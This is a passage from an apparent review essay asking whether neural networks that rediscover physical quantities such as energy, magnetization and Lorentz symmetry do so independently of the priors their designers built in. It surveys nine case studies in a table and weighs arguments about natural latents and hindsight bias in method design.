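Simulated magnets would be a good place to check this. At a temperature of 2, an Ising magnet is mostly up or mostly down, and distant regions are almost independent once this direction is known. A single spin points in the majority direction about 95.6% of the time, so observing one spin leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the direction, while observing a large block leaves almost none. The direction should therefore be an approximate natural latent between large, distant blocks. The exact size of the magnetization should not be, because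 at a fixed temperature its small fluctuations in one block are almost independent of those in another.

### The nine cases

The table's last column lists the main check for each case. An *ablation* means removing or changing a built-in assumption and training again.

| Case | Recovered | Data | Objective | Architecture | Readout | Selection | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas (Schmidt and Lipson) | energy | angles, velocities, chosen swings | find nontrivial constants | list of operations | recognition of the formula | formula at the jump in accuracy | ablation: energy survived approximately without sine and cosine |
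| Parameters (Iten and colleagues) | parameter counts, spring and damping parameters, mixed planetary angles | independent parameters, circular orbits | chosen questions, penalty on latents | number of latents, constant weekly steps | comparison with known parameters | no examples dropped, according to the designers | ablation: similar angles without the rule of constant steps |
| State variables from video | number of variables, ring of pendulum states | scenes with little other motion | predict or rebuild; later smoothness | narrow layer | rounding, fits to angle and velocity | in one study, most predictive of ten or more networks | ablation: fragmented variables without smoothness |
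| Conserved quantities | counts, energy, angular momentum | mostly positions and velocities | constancy along trajectories | smooth networks | fitted formulas | in one study, most constant of ten networks | variable absent: accuracy fell almost to chance |
| Energy in predictors (Bao) | energy-like quantity | video of a frictionless pendulum | predict frames | general world model | search for constant polynomials | all three final models reported | untrained: correlations up to 0.91; variable absent: nothing found |
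| Order parameters (Wetzel) | magnetization | complete spin configurations | variance or reconstruction | weighted sums or few latents | correlation with magnetization | number of latents matched to the model | variable loses its role: staggered magnetization instead |
| Symmetries (Yang and colleagues) | Lorentz group and scaling | relativistic simulator | transformed data resemble the originals | linear maps, seven generators | comparison with the spacetime interval | results varied in a later rerun | ablation: nine generators overlapped more |
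| Orbits (Liu and colleagues) | force or ellipse parameters | one planet, equal stellar masses | predict positions | length of context | probes for textbook quantities | best layer | ablation: changing the context changed the best-represented variables |
| Agreement between models (Huh and colleagues) | similar neighborhoods | human pictures and captions | several goals | many designs | similarity scores | best pair of layers | shuffled pairs: local agreement survived, most of the global trend did not |

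People supplied something in every row, but some contributions were closer to the answer than others. A narrow layer could be used for almost any compression task. A search with seven generators is much closer to its result, since the Lorentz transformations and scaling together have exactly seven.

A further difficulty with the readout column is that correlation alone can't establish what a network's internal state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes this point by applying an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to neural networks. A state that correlates with dogs also correlates with the light they reflect, and could represent either. Similarly, a frictionless pendulum's energy, largest angle and period all rise together as long as it doesn't swing over the top, so a correlation of 0.97 with energy doesn't show which of them a network tracks. The paper recommends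 examining how the rest of the network uses the state.

### Priors that any learner might need

A prior need not count against observer-independence if every successful learner would have to share it. Wentworth and Lorell give the clearest argument of this kind. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts of the world, so they expect a learner that predicts one part from the other through a narrow channel to represent it. It is also the largest variable that each part alone determines, so learners that must not rely on any single input should track it too. They offer both points as intuitions, not theorems.

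On this view, a narrow layer is a realistic model of a limit that all minds have, rather than an artificial hint. The counts of parameters and state variables fit the argument well. The orbit experiments fit it less well, because the length of a network's memory influenced whether it better represented force or the ellipse. Learners that all have such a limit can still arrive at different variables, because the size of the limit differs between them.

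Requiring smoothness can be justified in a similar way, since any learner with imprecise sensors has reason to ignore variables that jump. But rotating a pair of latents is smooth, so infinitely many sets of coordinates still meet the requirement.

A preference for sparse effects can rule out some of these. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that latents can be identifiable without data on time or environments if each affects the observations in a suitably sparse pattern. In a video of two pendulums side by side, the left pendulum's angle affects only the pixels on the left, whereas a rotated mixture of both angles affects pixels on both sides. The preference therefore favors the separate angles, and it reflects a real feature of the scene. It doesn't distinguish an angle θ from θ³, however, because both affect the same pixels.

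### Priors chosen with the answer in mind

The opposing view is that people chose these priors because they already knew what the programs should find. Gamella and colleagues make the most pointed version of this criticism, although they are writing about causal learning, not the rediscovery of physics. They observe that researchers mostly test new methods on synthetic data "generated according to their own underlying assumptions". Such tests support the theory behind a method but give little evidence of whether it works on real problems. They also see a conflict of interest when a method's creators validate it only on synthetic data they produced themselves.

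Several choices behind the results in the table fit this description, including SciNet's constant weekly steps, the relativistic simulator, the rounding of state-variable counts to even numbers, and the strength of Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty. The criticism is more serious because Locatello and colleagues found in their experiments that good settings were hard to recognize without the correct answers.

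The designers' knowledge of the answer can't explain results they did not expect, such as the third conserved quantity that AI Poincaré 2.0 counted. It also can't fully explain why the same program gave different answers for different systems, as Wetzel's PCA did for the ferromagnet and the antiferromagnet.

Researchers can also limit the influence of hindsight by making their choices early. Bao used three development models to choose the number of coordinates for his search, and fixed that number before evaluating the three models he reported. He set the damping for the control experiment from the simulator's states alone, before training any damped model. He still decided to look for a constant, but he could not adjust these settings to improve the final match with energy.

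The two views call for different tests. Bao and Wetzel changed the system and kept the program fixed, which shows whether the data influence the answer. Because the prior stays the same, this can't show that a different kind of learner would find the same variable. Showing that requires changing the prior while keeping the system fixed. In the table's ablations, the programs still approximately recovered energy and the planetary angles but not the ring of pendulum states, and the orbital variables they represented best were different.
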